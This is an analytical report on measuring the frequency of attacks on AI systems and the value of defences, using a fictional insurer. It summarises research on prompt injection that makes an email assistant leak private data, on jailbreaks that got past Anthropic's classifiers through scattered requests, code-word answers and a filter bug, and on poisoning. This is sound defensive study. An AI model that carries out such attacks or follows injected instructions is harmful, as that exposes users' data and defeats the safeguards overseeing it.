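Collections of case studies give examples of attacks but don't show how often they happen. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes researchers' demonstrations alongside real incidents such as the poisoning of Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Developers can see misuse that never reaches a public catalogue, but they choose what to publish. In 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who gave its model a false cover story, then used it to break into company networks and write ransom notes demanding up to $500,000. That November it reported an espionage campaign by a group it linked to the Chinese state. These cases show that serious misuse happens, but not how many similar attempts failed or went unnoticed. The ransom demands also don't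 show how much the victims lost.

Outside researchers' findings are also a patchy source. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that current arrangements for reporting jailbreaks do not work, even though Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks.

The insurer can get a better figure for prompt injection by sampling its own email. Suppose it receives two million emails a year, and its staff check a random 10,000 for hidden instructions and find three. That suggests 600 such emails a year, with a 95% range of roughly 120 to 1,750. If they find none, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 600 a year. Staff will miss some well-hidden instructions, and attacks may become more frequent next year, but the estimate is based on the insurer's own mail and a known number of emails.

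### Asking practitioners

Surveys can reach incidents that companies never made public. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, questioned 139 people who worked with machine learning. Asked whether they had experienced a circumvention of their AI systems, 24 of them (17.3%) said yes. When the researchers read the descriptions, only five were attacks on machine learning:

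- three cases of evasion, one by job applicants and two involving errors in how autonomous vehicles read images
- two cases of poisoning, one of them by workers who feared automation and sabotaged the labels they were paid to write

The other 19 replies described data breaches or ordinary security problems, or gave too little detail to classify. That leaves five confirmed attacks out of 139, or 3.6%, with a margin of error from about 1.5% to 8%. The headline figure of 17.3% would therefore overstate confirmed attacks almost fivefold. The participants also doubted that anyone had caused the two vehicle errors on purpose, and without those two the figure is 2.2%.

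The question had no time limit, so these percentages are not annual rates. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and online communities, including one devoted to a toolkit for testing attacks, so participants probably knew more about the subject than most practitioners. The survey predates the spread of chatbots and included no questions about prompt injection or jailbreaks.

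The findings on concern in Grosse and colleagues' study are more useful today. People who knew more about attacks on machine learning were more concerned about them, while people who had experienced a circumvention were not measurably more concerned about any particular attack. The study also included a made-up threat, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model. Participants were much less concerned about it than about the real attacks, but some still reported high concern. A practitioner's ranking of attacks may therefore reflect what that person has read more than what attackers do.

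The attacks that cause the most concern also change over time. Poisoning was the greatest concern in an earlier set of interviews with 28 organisations, which Grosse and colleagues cite. Data and model poisoning is fifth in OWASP's 2026 list, as SC Media reports. This may reflect a real change in attacks, or just the arrival of language models.

A risk's rank also depends on how the organisers group attacks. OWASP's scoring system for agents has its own list of ten risks, ordered by experts' assessments of severity, with the most severe first. Manipulation of an agent's goals and instructions, which includes prompt injection, comes last. But the agent list puts some injection attacks under the misuse of tools, which comes first, so the two lists do not necessarily contradict each other. Even so, an insurer that read only one list could reach the opposite view of how urgent prompt injection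 is from an insurer that read only the other. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes the people who compiled the list as saying that disagreements between vote and data "taught us more than the agreements did". For a buyer, the disagreement is mainly a reason not to treat a risk's rank as a measure of how often it occurs.

### Which attacks have usable counts

The evidence varies greatly between attack classes:

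| Attack class | Best available evidence on frequency | Usable as a rate? |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | ID.me's count of over 80,000 attempts in half a year; firms' own records of fraud and spam | Yes, for a firm that checks its own cases |
| Prompt injection | Few public incidents; samples of a firm's own mail | Only from the firm's own sample |
| Jailbreaks | Developers' logs, which they publish selectively | By developers, and by firms with their own chatbot logs |
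| Poisoning | Two reports among 139 practitioners; a few famous cases | Hardly |
| Model extraction | No confirmed case in the same survey | No |
| Membership inference | No confirmed case in the same survey | No |

This pattern arises because victims are more likely to discover evasion than either of the two privacy attacks. A fraudulent claim or spam message reaches the firm it targets, and someone eventually discovers the deception. A rival copying a model sends queries that look like a customer's, and someone who infers a patient's diagnosis may never tell anyone. The absence of recorded cases is therefore weaker evidence of safety for the privacy attacks than it would be for evasion.

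An insurer should not scale even ID.me's count of evasion attempts to its own number of customers. The count covers only the attempts that ID.me detected, at a time when unemployment benefits attracted unusual numbers of fraudsters.

### Turning opinions into ranges

Where counts are missing, the insurer has to ask experts for estimates. It is better to ask each expert for a range they are 90% sure contains the true value than for a single best guess, which hides how little they know. Experts should give their ranges alone, before any discussion. The insurer can include a few questions with known answers, such as last year's number of rejected claims. An expert whose ranges miss half of those answers is overconfident, and the insurer should widen that person's other ranges.

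Suppose the experts settle on these ranges for prompt injection:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Chance each succeeds | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
| Harm of a success | £100 | £1,000 | £10,000 |
| Loss a year | £700 | £20,000 | £560,000 |

The last row assumes that errors in the three estimates are independent and that each estimate follows a lognormal distribution, in which being ten times too high is as likely as being ten times too low. Multiplying the three low values together and the three high values together would give a wider range, £100 to £4 million, but all three estimates are unlikely to be that far off in the same direction.

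More testing would barely narrow the range of the estimated annual loss. Even if the insurer learned the success rate exactly, the range would still run from about £770 to £520,000. Researchers have worked hardest to measure the success rate, but it contributes least to the uncertainty in this example. Sampling the inbox would help more, because it would reduce the uncertainty about the number of attempts from a factor of ten in each direction to a factor of about four. The high end of the annual loss would then be about 240 times the low end, instead of 780 times.

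Using ranges also raises the expected loss to about £155,000. Multiplying the middle values still gives £20,000, as in the first table, but that is the median, so the true figure is equally likely to be higher or lower. The expected loss is the mean, and a small chance of a very large figure raises it.

The insurer has years of evasion claims to go by, so suppose each of the three estimates for evasion is uncertain by only a factor of two in each direction. The middle value is then £40,000, the range is £12,000 to £133,000 and the average is about £52,000. Evasion costs twice as much as prompt injection by the middle values, but prompt injection costs three times as much by the averages. The reversal depends entirely on how likely the experts think a very bad outcome is, for which they have the least evidence. The insurer should therefore work out which defences it would choose under each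 set of figures. If the choices differ, the most useful next step is probably to find out how much a single hijacked email could cost, for example by listing every file and account that the assistant can reach.

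## Measuring what each defence adds, alone and in combination

The insurer's expected losses describe the firm as it is now. To choose a defence, it needs to know how much each one would change those losses. A mail filter lowers the chance that an attack succeeds. Removing the assistant's access to medical files lowers the harm of a success. Checking who opens an account makes attacks more expensive, which may lower the number of attempts. Every defence also has side costs, so

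net benefit = loss without the defence − loss with it − side costs

Prompt injection costs the insurer £20,000 a year by the middle estimates. Suppose a filter stops nine in ten of the injections that would have succeeded, which saves £18,000. If it also holds back one in a thousand of the firm's two million emails, staff must find and release about 2,000 genuine ones. At £5 each, that costs £10,000, so the filter is worth buying for less than £8,000 a year. If it held back two in a thousand, the staff cost would rise to £20,000, which is more than the filter saves, and it would lose money even if it were free.

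Reports should list other side effects, such as delay and lost accuracy, separately, because a two-second delay matters more in a chatbot than in a claims model.

Evaluators can easily count the same improvement twice, once as a lower attack success rate and again as a higher cost to the attacker. If a filter cuts the success rate to a tenth, the attacker's cost per success automatically rises tenfold. The higher cost is an additional benefit only if it makes some attackers give up.

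### Constitutional Classifiers

Few defences have as full a public record of benefits and drawbacks as the filters Anthropic built to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) starts from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what the model may discuss (school chemistry) and may not (purifying restricted chemicals). A language model uses the rules to write example requests and answers, and the team trains two classifiers on these examples. The input classifier reads the user's request. The output classifier scores the answer as it appears and cuts it off if the score gets too high.

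The paper covers two versions of the system, and its best-known results come from different versions. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the first version and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got it to answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. None of their 113 reports showed a jailbreak that got all ten questions answered with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. But this version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for customers to tolerate.

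The second version, which covered only chemical weapons, was practical to use. In an automated test, adding the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86%, with only the model's own safety training, to under 5%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and computation rose by 23.7%. However, this version had faced only automated attacks. The thousands of hours of human testing were done on the first version, which was too impractical to sell, so they don't show how well the second resists human attackers.

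The increase of 0.38 percentage points comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. Refusals rose more for chemistry questions, so chemistry students face more of the extra refusals than the average suggests.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what share of requests are jailbreak attempts. If the share is one in 10,000, a million requests contain 100 attempts. The classifiers would stop at least 81 of them and cause about 3,800 extra refusals, or 47 for each jailbreak stopped. If the share is one in 1,000, they would cause about five extra refusals for each jailbreak stopped.

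### What the redesign changed

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Anthropic, reports two weaknesses in the original design. Attackers could get a forbidden request past the input classifier by scattering its pieces through harmless material. They could also get the model to answer in code words, which the output classifier could not interpret because it was not given the question.

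These disguises made the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a set of difficult science questions, but only 49% under one disguise and 32.3% under another. By forcing attackers to use disguises, the filters reduced the harm of a successful attack, which a success rate doesn't measure. The gap between the two disguises suggests that attackers could find others that impair the model less.

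The redesign took three steps:

- The team replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the question.
- It then put a cheaper classifier in front, which checks everything and passes about 10% of traffic to the expensive one.
- Finally, it replaced the cheaper classifier with a probe, a simple formula that reads signals the guarded model has already computed while writing its answer.

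The cheaper classifier had accounted for about 77% of the computing bill because it read all the traffic. The probe costs almost nothing.

Paid testers attacked all four designs. The table counts high-risk jailbreaks, which got the system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half as much detail as an unrestricted model gives.

| Design | High-risk jailbreaks found | Per million test queries | Computation (original = 100) | Real traffic refused |
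|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate classifiers | 13 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for question and answer | 2 | 8.8 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheaper classifier first | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is the firmest result. The final design uses about 29 times less than the original pair of classifiers. The roughly 40-fold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report is relative to the design that used the most computation.

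The improvement in refusals is smaller than it first appears. The paper compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but the team's own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic. The last step of the redesign raised refusals by about 140 per million requests. Some of the refused requests may have been real attacks, so wrongful refusals could be fewer than total refusals in every row.

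The evidence on robustness is thinner. The final design had 73% fewer high-risk jailbreaks per query than the original, but its rate is based on a single jailbreak. If the two designs were equally easy to break, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time. The three newer designs together had eight jailbreaks in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the original, and chance would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time. These results are decent evidence that reading the question and answer together helps, but weak evidence that the probe made the system harder to break. A buyer might still prefer the probe, since it costs an eighth as much as the design before it and shows no sign of being weaker.

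The comparison isn't a clean experiment, however, because the classifiers guarded different models and Anthropic changed the test between rounds, replacing four of the eight questions, raising the top reward and giving testers more help. Experts outside the reward programme also found universal jailbreaks for the third design, with automated tools and a lot of effort.

### Defending Gemini against prompt injection

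Google DeepMind measured defences for an assistant much like the insurer's. In the tests described in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a user asks Gemini to summarise an email or calendar invitation that contains hidden instructions to send the attacker private information from the conversation, such as a passport number. The team ran three automated attacks on a version of Gemini 2.0 without defences. In every setting, at least one attack succeeded in more than 70% of test conversations. A highly successful injection could cost less than $10 to create.

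The team then added eight defences, one at a time, in a single scenario. Four changed the prompt. Three of these helped only slightly, but the fourth, a warning not to reveal private information, worked much better. Shi and colleagues think this was because the warning came after the untrusted text; a similar explanation placed before the text did little. The other four defences tried to detect attacks, with middling results. One looked for improbable text, but even when the team let it reject 1% of harmless material, the best attack succeeded more than 90% of the time.

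These results came from attacks developed against the undefended model, so the team repeated the test with attacks adapted to each defence. The adaptive attack did at least as well as the fixed one in 16 of the 24 pairings of attack and defence. It did worse in the other eight, probably because the attacker's search had failed, so the safe way to measure a defence's effect is to use whichever attack did better.

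The warning can also block legitimate requests. A user may want the assistant to send a passport number to a travel agent, but a model told never to reveal private data can't do it. Shi and colleagues also used the warning to create training examples. They generated thousands of successful attacks, recorded the model's safe responses with the warning in place, and trained Gemini to respond that way without it. They report no noticeable loss of ability on other tasks, but do not consider the training a sufficient defence by itself.

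Persistent attackers still succeed against later Gemini models, as the agent-swarm test of Gemini 4 Argon showed. That test doesn't measure how much the training helped, because that would require testing the same model without the training, which only Google can do. The insurer can measure what its own filters add to a purchased model, but has to rely on the developer's account of what the safety training adds.

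### Do two filters miss the same attacks?

Shi and colleagues recommend defences at every layer of a system, as do many security experts. How much a second layer adds depends on which attacks get past the first:

share that both miss = share that A misses × share of those that B also misses

Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks together miss 1% if their errors are independent, but still miss 10% if they miss the same attacks.

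Two filters can miss the same attacks even if they share no flaw. Suppose 80% of attacks are crude and each filter misses 1% of them, while the other 20% are skilful and each filter misses 46% of those. Each filter then misses 10% of attacks overall. Even if their errors are independent within each group, together they miss 4.2% rather than 1% (10% of 10%), because most of the attacks that get past the first filter are skilful. An attacker who sends only skilful attacks gets past both filters 21% of the time.

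The evidence suggests that real filters fall between the two extremes. Sharma and colleagues added their defences one by one and replayed a sample of the testers' prompts:

| Defences in place | Prompts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Safety training | 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The first figure is low because many testers had reworded the questions until they were nearly harmless. The output classifier stopped three quarters of the successful prompts that the input classifier had let through, so the two don't miss all the same attacks. Their errors would be independent if 3.5% of the prompts, a quarter of 14%, succeeded against the output classifier alone. If only 1% did, the two classifiers would overlap considerably.

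The order in which a team adds defences also affects how much each one appears to contribute. The input classifier appears to remove 12 percentage points and the output classifier 1.5, but the output classifier would probably have appeared to remove much more if the team had added it first.

Cunningham and colleagues measured the overlap between defences directly, using about 7,000 exchanges from human attacks. The probe's scores agreed less closely with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Averaging the probe's score with a classifier's also stopped more attacks than averaging two classifiers' scores, although the probe needs far less computation. All three were trained on the same kind of data, so the advantage probably arises because the probe uses the model's internal signals, while the classifiers use text. If so, buying a similar text filter from a second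 supplier may add little.

A skilled attacker will look for attacks that every layer misses. Anthropic's original pair of classifiers stopped most attempts, but testers found four jailbreaks that got past both on all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work. Each classifier checked only half of the exchange, which attackers could exploit. A single classifier that checked the whole exchange did better than the pair, so a second layer isn't always the best use of the money.

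Layers can also fail together because of an ordinary bug in software they share, however well they complement each other. In the 2025 test, one jailbreak seemed to work on everything until the team found a bug that let up to 128 tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the output.

The insurer's mail filter and its human check on outgoing mail probably share fewer misses than two filters would, because the filter looks for hostile wording and the reviewer sees where a file is going. But a reviewer who trusts the filter may read less carefully. To measure the overlap, the insurer should send the same attacks through both and record each result, even when the filter has already flagged the attack. With 1,000 attacks, both defences would miss about ten if their misses were independent and 42 if they overlapped as in the example above, a difference that is easy to detect. With only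 100 attacks, the expected counts would be about one and four, which are hard to tell apart.

### When one defence undermines another

A defence can also make another attack easier, even within the same attack class. Safety training on Qwen3-4B, for example, made gradient attacks more successful. It can also happen between classes. Some owners plant a hidden trigger in their model as a watermark, so they can later prove that a copy was stolen. The watermark works the same way as a poisoner's trigger, so a tool that removes poisoned triggers may also remove the watermark.

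*Landseer* (Sharma, Agbozo and colleagues, 2026) presents software for finding such conflicts by experiment. The paper distinguishes two kinds of composability, the ability of defences to work together. Defences are structurally composable if one can use what another produces, so that the whole chain runs. They are qualitatively composable if they can operate together without significantly weakening each other or the model.

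The team had to rule out many published defences before it could test them in combination. Of the 35 it examined, 11 had no public code, six would not run properly and four handled only tables of data, while the tests used images. The team added 11 of the remaining 14 to the software. A buyer who planned from the literature alone would have had no working code for nearly half of the 35.

The team tested more than 700 combinations on a small image classifier, including 15 pairs that other researchers had already studied. Eight of those 15 pairs conflicted, including all five that contained adversarial training. The other methods in those five pairs were a trigger-removal tool, a watermark, a fingerprint (another way to recognise a stolen copy), a tool that explains the model's answers, and differential privacy.

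The conflict between adversarial training and differential privacy matters to the insurer, which is considering both for its claims model. *Landseer* cites an argument by Martin Strobel and Reza Shokri that adversarial training changes a model's decision boundaries in ways that make membership inference easier. One plausible reason is that the model learns to give the same answer for inputs close to each training record, which can make those records stand out. Reversing the order may not help, since private training also conflicted with a network that cleans inputs to guard against evasion.

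Timing also affected the results. Adversarial training conflicted with a tool that repaired the model afterwards, but worked better when the team removed suspect records before training. The order of two defences sometimes mattered only when a third was present, which testing in pairs would not have revealed. For example, removing suspect records before adding a watermark gave better results than removing them afterwards, but only if the owner also used adversarial training or trigger removal.

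Researchers have had limited success in predicting conflicts between defences without experiments. As *Landseer* recounts, Vasisht Duddu, Sebastian Szyller and N. Asokan showed in a 2024 survey that a defence against one risk can unintentionally change others, including risks to privacy and fairness. The survey did not cover how defences affect each other. In a follow-up, Duddu and colleagues proposed a way to predict whether two defences would conflict. It predicted that adversarial training and trigger removal would be compatible, but their experiments found a conflict. *Landseer* contradicts earlier work on three of the 15 pairs, perhaps because the studies used different versions of the same kind of defence. Because a conflict between two types of defence may not apply to every version of them, a buyer should test the actual products.

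Some of the conflicts may also be noise. The team counts a change of 2% to 5% as moderate interference but allows for differences of up to 3% between repeated runs of the same defence, so changes above 5% are more trustworthy. The privacy results come from an ε of 50. Even an ε of 8 gives almost no formal protection, so these results show little about a setting strict enough to be useful. The team also reports that defences applied before or during training interfered in more than 95% of combinations, but it counts improvements as interference.

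### What to measure when effects do not add up

Even when defences are compatible, their combined saving is rarely the sum of their separate savings. Suppose the insurer considers two mail filters, each of which would save £18,000 of the £20,000 annual loss by itself. Together they would save £19,800 if their errors were independent, and £18,000 if they missed the same attacks. Between these two cases, the second filter adds at most £1,800, although its supplier can truthfully claim that it saves £18,000 by itself. If it also held back 2,000 genuine letters that the first filter lets through, the insurer would pay another £10,000 in side costs for a saving of at most £1,800.

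The difference between a joint result and the sum of its parts is called an interaction:

interaction = saving from A and B together − saving from A alone − saving from B alone

For the independent filters, it is £19,800 − £36,000, or −£16,200. A negative figure means the defences overlap or conflict, and a positive one means they help each other. The insurer should calculate side costs jointly too, because two filters may hold back many of the same letters. An expensive filter also becomes much cheaper when another selects what it needs to read, as in Anthropic's redesign.

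A framework therefore has to score the combinations that an organisation could buy. With five proposals and money for two, the insurer has 16 options: ten pairs, five single defences and nothing at all. For each option, the framework needs the success rate of every relevant class of attack, including those the defences aren't meant to address, as well as the harm a successful attack would do and the defences' side effects.

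The insurer can save work by first testing the pairs of defences that are likely to interact. Four of the ten pairs combine a defence for the email assistant with one for the claims model. These systems share little, so adding the separate effects is probably accurate enough. The mail filter and the human check need a joint test, and so do retraining and differential privacy. The other four pairs include the team that watches the logs, whose value depends on how many attacks the other defence leaves for it to find.

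To test the two defences jointly on the claims model, the insurer would train four versions: one with neither defence, one with each defence alone, and one with both. It would measure evasion, membership inference and accuracy on honest claims for all four. It should train each version several times, because a difference of two or three points between single runs could be due to chance.

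## Dividing a budget among attack classes

An owner who knows what every combination of defences would save still has to choose one. In the simplest case, with one model and one defence, the owner must decide whether making the model more robust is worth more mistakes on inputs that are not attacks.

### When a robust model pays for itself

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, compare the cost of errors with and without robust training. In their formula, p is the share of inputs that are hostile, A is the ordinary model's accuracy, and z is the accuracy that robust training gives up. An ordinary error costs cₙ and an error on a hostile input costs cₐ. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model does as well on hostile inputs as on honest ones. The two models then cost the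 same when

cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp = cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z)

The left side is the ordinary model's errors on honest inputs plus all the attacks. The right side is the robust model's errors on both kinds of input. Collecting the terms gives

cₐ / cₙ = (1 − p)z / (p(A − z))

Take a model with 95% accuracy, of which robust training would cost five points, and suppose 1% of inputs are hostile. In 10,000 inputs, the robust model would stop 90 of the 100 attacks and make 495 extra errors on the 9,900 honest inputs. A successful attack must therefore cost 495/90, or 5.5 times, as much as an ordinary error before robust training breaks even. (This is the Software Engineering Institute's rule for hardening a model, with the benefit and the cost filled in.)

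Suppose that passing a fraudulent claim costs the insurer £4,000 and misjudging an honest one costs £100. The ratio is 40, so robust training pays if more than about one claim in 720 is hostile. At 40 attempts a year, it pays for a firm that handles fewer than about 29,000 claims a year.

Both assumptions about attacks favour the robust model, so 5.5 is a low estimate of the ratio. If attacks succeed 60% of the time against the ordinary model and 30% against the robust one, robust training stops 30 attacks in 100, and the ratio rises to 16.5.

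Training costs further raise the error cost at which robust training is worthwhile. If both kinds of error cost the same amount c, and robust training adds D per prediction, it breaks even at c = D / (pA − z). An extra $100,000 spread over a million predictions adds 10 cents to each. With 1% hostile inputs and a loss of half a point of accuracy, each error would then have to cost at least $22 for robust training to break even. If the accuracy loss is 0.95 points or more, robust training cannot save money at equal error costs, no matter how little the training costs.

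The paper's first equation is the one to work from, because the simplified version drops a z and the line that adds training costs has a minus sign where it needs a plus. The equation also implies that robustness brings the most benefit when the standard model is most accurate, since the number of attacks stopped rises with A, but Raff and colleagues write the opposite.

The hardest input to estimate is p, but Raff and colleagues suggest auditing randomly chosen predictions to estimate an upper limit for it. If staff check 3,000 predictions and find no attacks, they can be 95% confident that p is below 0.1%. In the example above, a successful attack would then have to cost at least 55 times as much as an ordinary error.

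### Which attacks justify robust training

Raff and colleagues also judge how realistic each type of attack is, depending on what the attacker knows:

| Attack | Little or partial knowledge of the model | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Realistic | Impractical |
| Model extraction and recovery of training data | Solvable by other means | Impractical |
| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Impractical |

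They recommend considering robust training only for the attacks they call realistic. They argue that somebody with full knowledge of a model has usually broken into the company already and has easier ways to do harm. Partial knowledge helps an attacker much less. In one evaluation they cite, attacks with partial knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attacks with full knowledge.

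These entries are the researchers' own judgements, and their eight case studies are better evidence. In the costliest case, fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a Chinese tax office's facial recognition checks, and obtained $77 million. Registering people in person would probably have stopped them for less money than a more robust face model. Robust training was one of the few workable remedies for Cylance, an antivirus company, because it sold its product to home users and anybody could reverse-engineer it.

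Parts of the grid are out of date. It has no row for prompt injection or jailbreaks, which strangers can attempt without knowing anything about the model. The last column assumes that owners keep their models' parameters secret, but a firm that builds on an open-weight model gives every attacker that knowledge. For poisoning, Raff and colleagues recommend digital signatures, which reveal whether anyone has altered a record after collection. Signatures can't help with records that are already malicious when they arrive, such as the emails attackers sent to retrain Gmail's spam filter. Raff and colleagues discount model extraction because a thief could as easily build a new model. That argument is convincing for a translation service with thousands of language pairs, but less so for a claims model whose training data a rival cannot get.

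They also left out attacks that people carried out by hand, such as the poisoning of Tay. This makes sense when deciding whether to pay for robust training, which would not have prevented that attack. It would be a mistake when deciding which losses to spend money preventing, because a firm can lose just as much to a fraudster who wears a mask as to one who uses an algorithm. Despite their title, Raff and colleagues make exceptions for governments, financial institutions and companies whose models other firms build into their products.

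### How much to spend in total

A finance director may want to know how large the whole security budget should be. The best-known answer comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), of the University of Maryland. Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, set it out with four quantities: the probability p that an attack occurs, the probability v that it succeeds against the present defences, the loss ℓ if it does, and the extra spending z. Spending reduces the probability of success from v to S(z, v), so

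net benefit = (v − S(z, v)) × p × ℓ − z

The model assumes that a system with no vulnerability stays that way, that vulnerability doesn't change if the owner spends nothing, and that each extra dollar reduces it less than the one before. The owner should keep spending until an extra dollar prevents only a dollar of losses.

Suppose the expected loss is $200,000 a year, and that spending z dollars divides it by 1 + z/50,000. The first $50,000 halves the loss and saves $100,000. The next $50,000 would reduce it from $100,000 to about $67,000, which saves less than it costs. The best amount to spend is exactly $50,000, a quarter of the original expected loss.

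Gordon and Loeb found that for two families of S, the best spending never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. This limit depends on defences that improve smoothly with spending, though many people quote it as a general rule. Real defences often can't be bought in part. If a $60 lock removes a $100 expected loss, the owner should buy it, even though it costs 60% of the loss.

The most vulnerable system isn't always the best place to spend. In one of the two families, a fixed sum, say $100,000, reduces the probability of a breach to its square. With $1 million at stake, that sum cuts the expected loss by $47,500 if the probability starts at 5%, $250,000 if it starts at 50%, and $90,000 if it starts at 90%. A buyer who ranked systems by attack success rate would spend first on the 90% system, for an expected net loss of $10,000.

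The evidence for the model is limited. Colorado State University's lecture notes *Gordon-Loeb Models* point out that Gordon and Loeb derived it from economic concepts without using any data. The Robert H. Smith School of Business (2007), part of Gordon and Loeb's own university, says later tests "at least partially confirmed" it. A user also needs to know how much protection a dollar buys, and *SECAdvisor* (2023), which presents a planning tool built on the model, notes that this varies by scenario.

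The original model covers a single period, but attacks often come in bursts, for example after somebody publishes a flaw. In one simulation by Callegaro and colleagues, each attack triggers an average of 0.6 more, so 27 independent attacks become 67.5 in the long run. They find that an owner who raises spending as attacks arrive does significantly better than one who fixes the amount in advance. *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (2021) extends the model to several periods and to sudden jumps in what defences can do. A change in technology may then lower the best amount to spend.

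Finally, ℓ covers only the firm's own loss. If a hijacked assistant sends out medical files, much of the harm falls on customers. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) describes an extension by Gordon and colleagues that includes harm to outsiders. Counting this harm raises the best amount to spend by at most 37% of the outsiders' expected loss. This limit has the same weakness as the original 37% rule, but the extension does show that a firm that counts only its own losses errs towards spending too little.

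### Four defences and $100,000

Most owners have a fixed budget and a list of defences, so they need to compare particular purchases. Consider a firm larger than the insurer, with these invented losses:

| Attack class | Attempts a year | Chance each succeeds | Harm of a success | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 200 | 5% | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| Evasion of the fraud model | 1,000 | 10% | $1,500 | $150,000 |
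| Poisoning | 0.02 | 50% | $5 million | $50,000 |

Suppliers offer four defences. The yearly costs include side effects such as delays and wrongly blocked work.

| Defence | Yearly cost | Effect | Saving | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: mail filter | $60,000 | 60% fewer injections succeed | $120,000 | $60,000 |
| B: robust fraud model | $90,000 | 50% fewer evasions succeed | $75,000 | −$15,000 |
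| C: checks on training data | $30,000 | 80% fewer poisonings succeed | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| D: limits on the assistant's permissions | $50,000 | 70% less harm per injection | $140,000 | $90,000 |

With $100,000 to spend, the firm can afford any single defence, or A and C together, or C and D together. Buying C and D is best, with a net benefit of $100,000, and leaves $20,000 unspent. Buying A and C would have a net benefit of $70,000.

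A buyer who looked only at attack success rates would never choose D. With D, 5% of injections still succeed, ten a year as before, but each does $6,000 of harm instead of $20,000. A security team that wanted to stop prompt injection might well buy the filter, because filters block attacks. If the figures are right, following the calculation instead would leave the firm $30,000 a year better off.

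The preference for D over A is also the most reliable part of the result. D costs less and removes a larger share of the same loss, so it is better whether the firm faces 20 injections a year or 20,000. The firm needs only the two percentages, which it can measure by attacking the assistant and listing what a hijacked assistant could reach.

The filter would not be worth buying even with a larger budget. With D in place, injections cost only $60,000 a year, so the filter would cost $60,000 to save $36,000. This assumes that the filter stops harmful and harmless injections equally often.

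How wrong can the other estimates be before the choice changes?

- D pays for itself as long as the firm faces at least 72 injection attempts a year, about a third of the estimate.
- B pays for itself above 1,200 evasion attempts a year, 20% more than the estimate. The firm can check this against its own fraud records.
- C pays for itself only above 0.015 poisoning attempts a year, or one in 67 years. The estimate is one in 50.

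No firm has records that could distinguish one attempt in 50 years from one in 67. Poisoning is also among the attacks with the fewest usable incident counts, so the decision to buy C depends on the number the firm knows least about. The amount of research on an attack is no substitute for incident counts. He, Meng and colleagues (2019) found in *Towards Security Threats of Deep Learning Systems* that about 47% of the 245 papers they surveyed dealt with adversarial inputs, but researchers choose topics for many reasons besides how often attacks happen.

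The firm can at least work out what a mistake would cost. If nobody ever tries to poison its data, the firm wastes $30,000 a year on C. If somebody tries once every ten years, going without C costs the firm $170,000 a year on average.

### A case with measured success rates

In *Quantifying Return on Security Controls in LLM Systems*, Moulton, O'Brien and Hastings (2025) did a similar calculation for a small but real system. They gave a language model access to 100,000 lines of invented names and social security numbers, then attacked it in five ways with automated tools. They estimated the chance of success as (successes + 1) / (attempts + 2), so that no successes in 50 attempts still counts as a 1.9% risk. They drew losses at random from ranges based on an IBM report, such as $5,000 to $500,000 for a leak of personal data.

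Of the three defences tested, one denied the model access to the records, another blanked out personal details before the model saw them, and the third filtered the model's answers.

| Defence | Expected loss | Loss avoided per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|
| None | $313,712 | – |
| Access control | $18,966 | $9.83 |
| Redaction | $134,425 | $5.97 |
| Answer filter | $312,256 | $0.05 |

As in the invented case, limiting what the model can reach does far more than filtering. No type of attack succeeded less often with the filter than without it, so the filter's five cents are not a real saving, and the $1,456 difference must come from randomness in the simulated losses.

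The returns should be treated with more caution than the ranking. Moulton and colleagues priced every defence at $30,000, so the last column repeats the middle one in another form. They simulated access control by making the records unreachable, but did not account for the effect on honest users who need them. They also tested only one configuration of the filter.

More importantly, the losses are for one attack of each type, and the calculation ignores how often attacks occur. Access control avoids about $295,000 per round of five attacks, so at $30,000 a year it would roughly pay for itself if such a round happened once a decade. The results also depend on the mix of attacks. Nearly all the benefit of redaction comes from preventing direct leaks of personal data. If attackers tried those a tenth as often as the other four types, redaction would avoid only about $0.65 in losses per dollar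 spent, and access control about $4.50. Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, similarly objects to security tests that report one overall coverage figure, because that figure hides which defence stops which threat.

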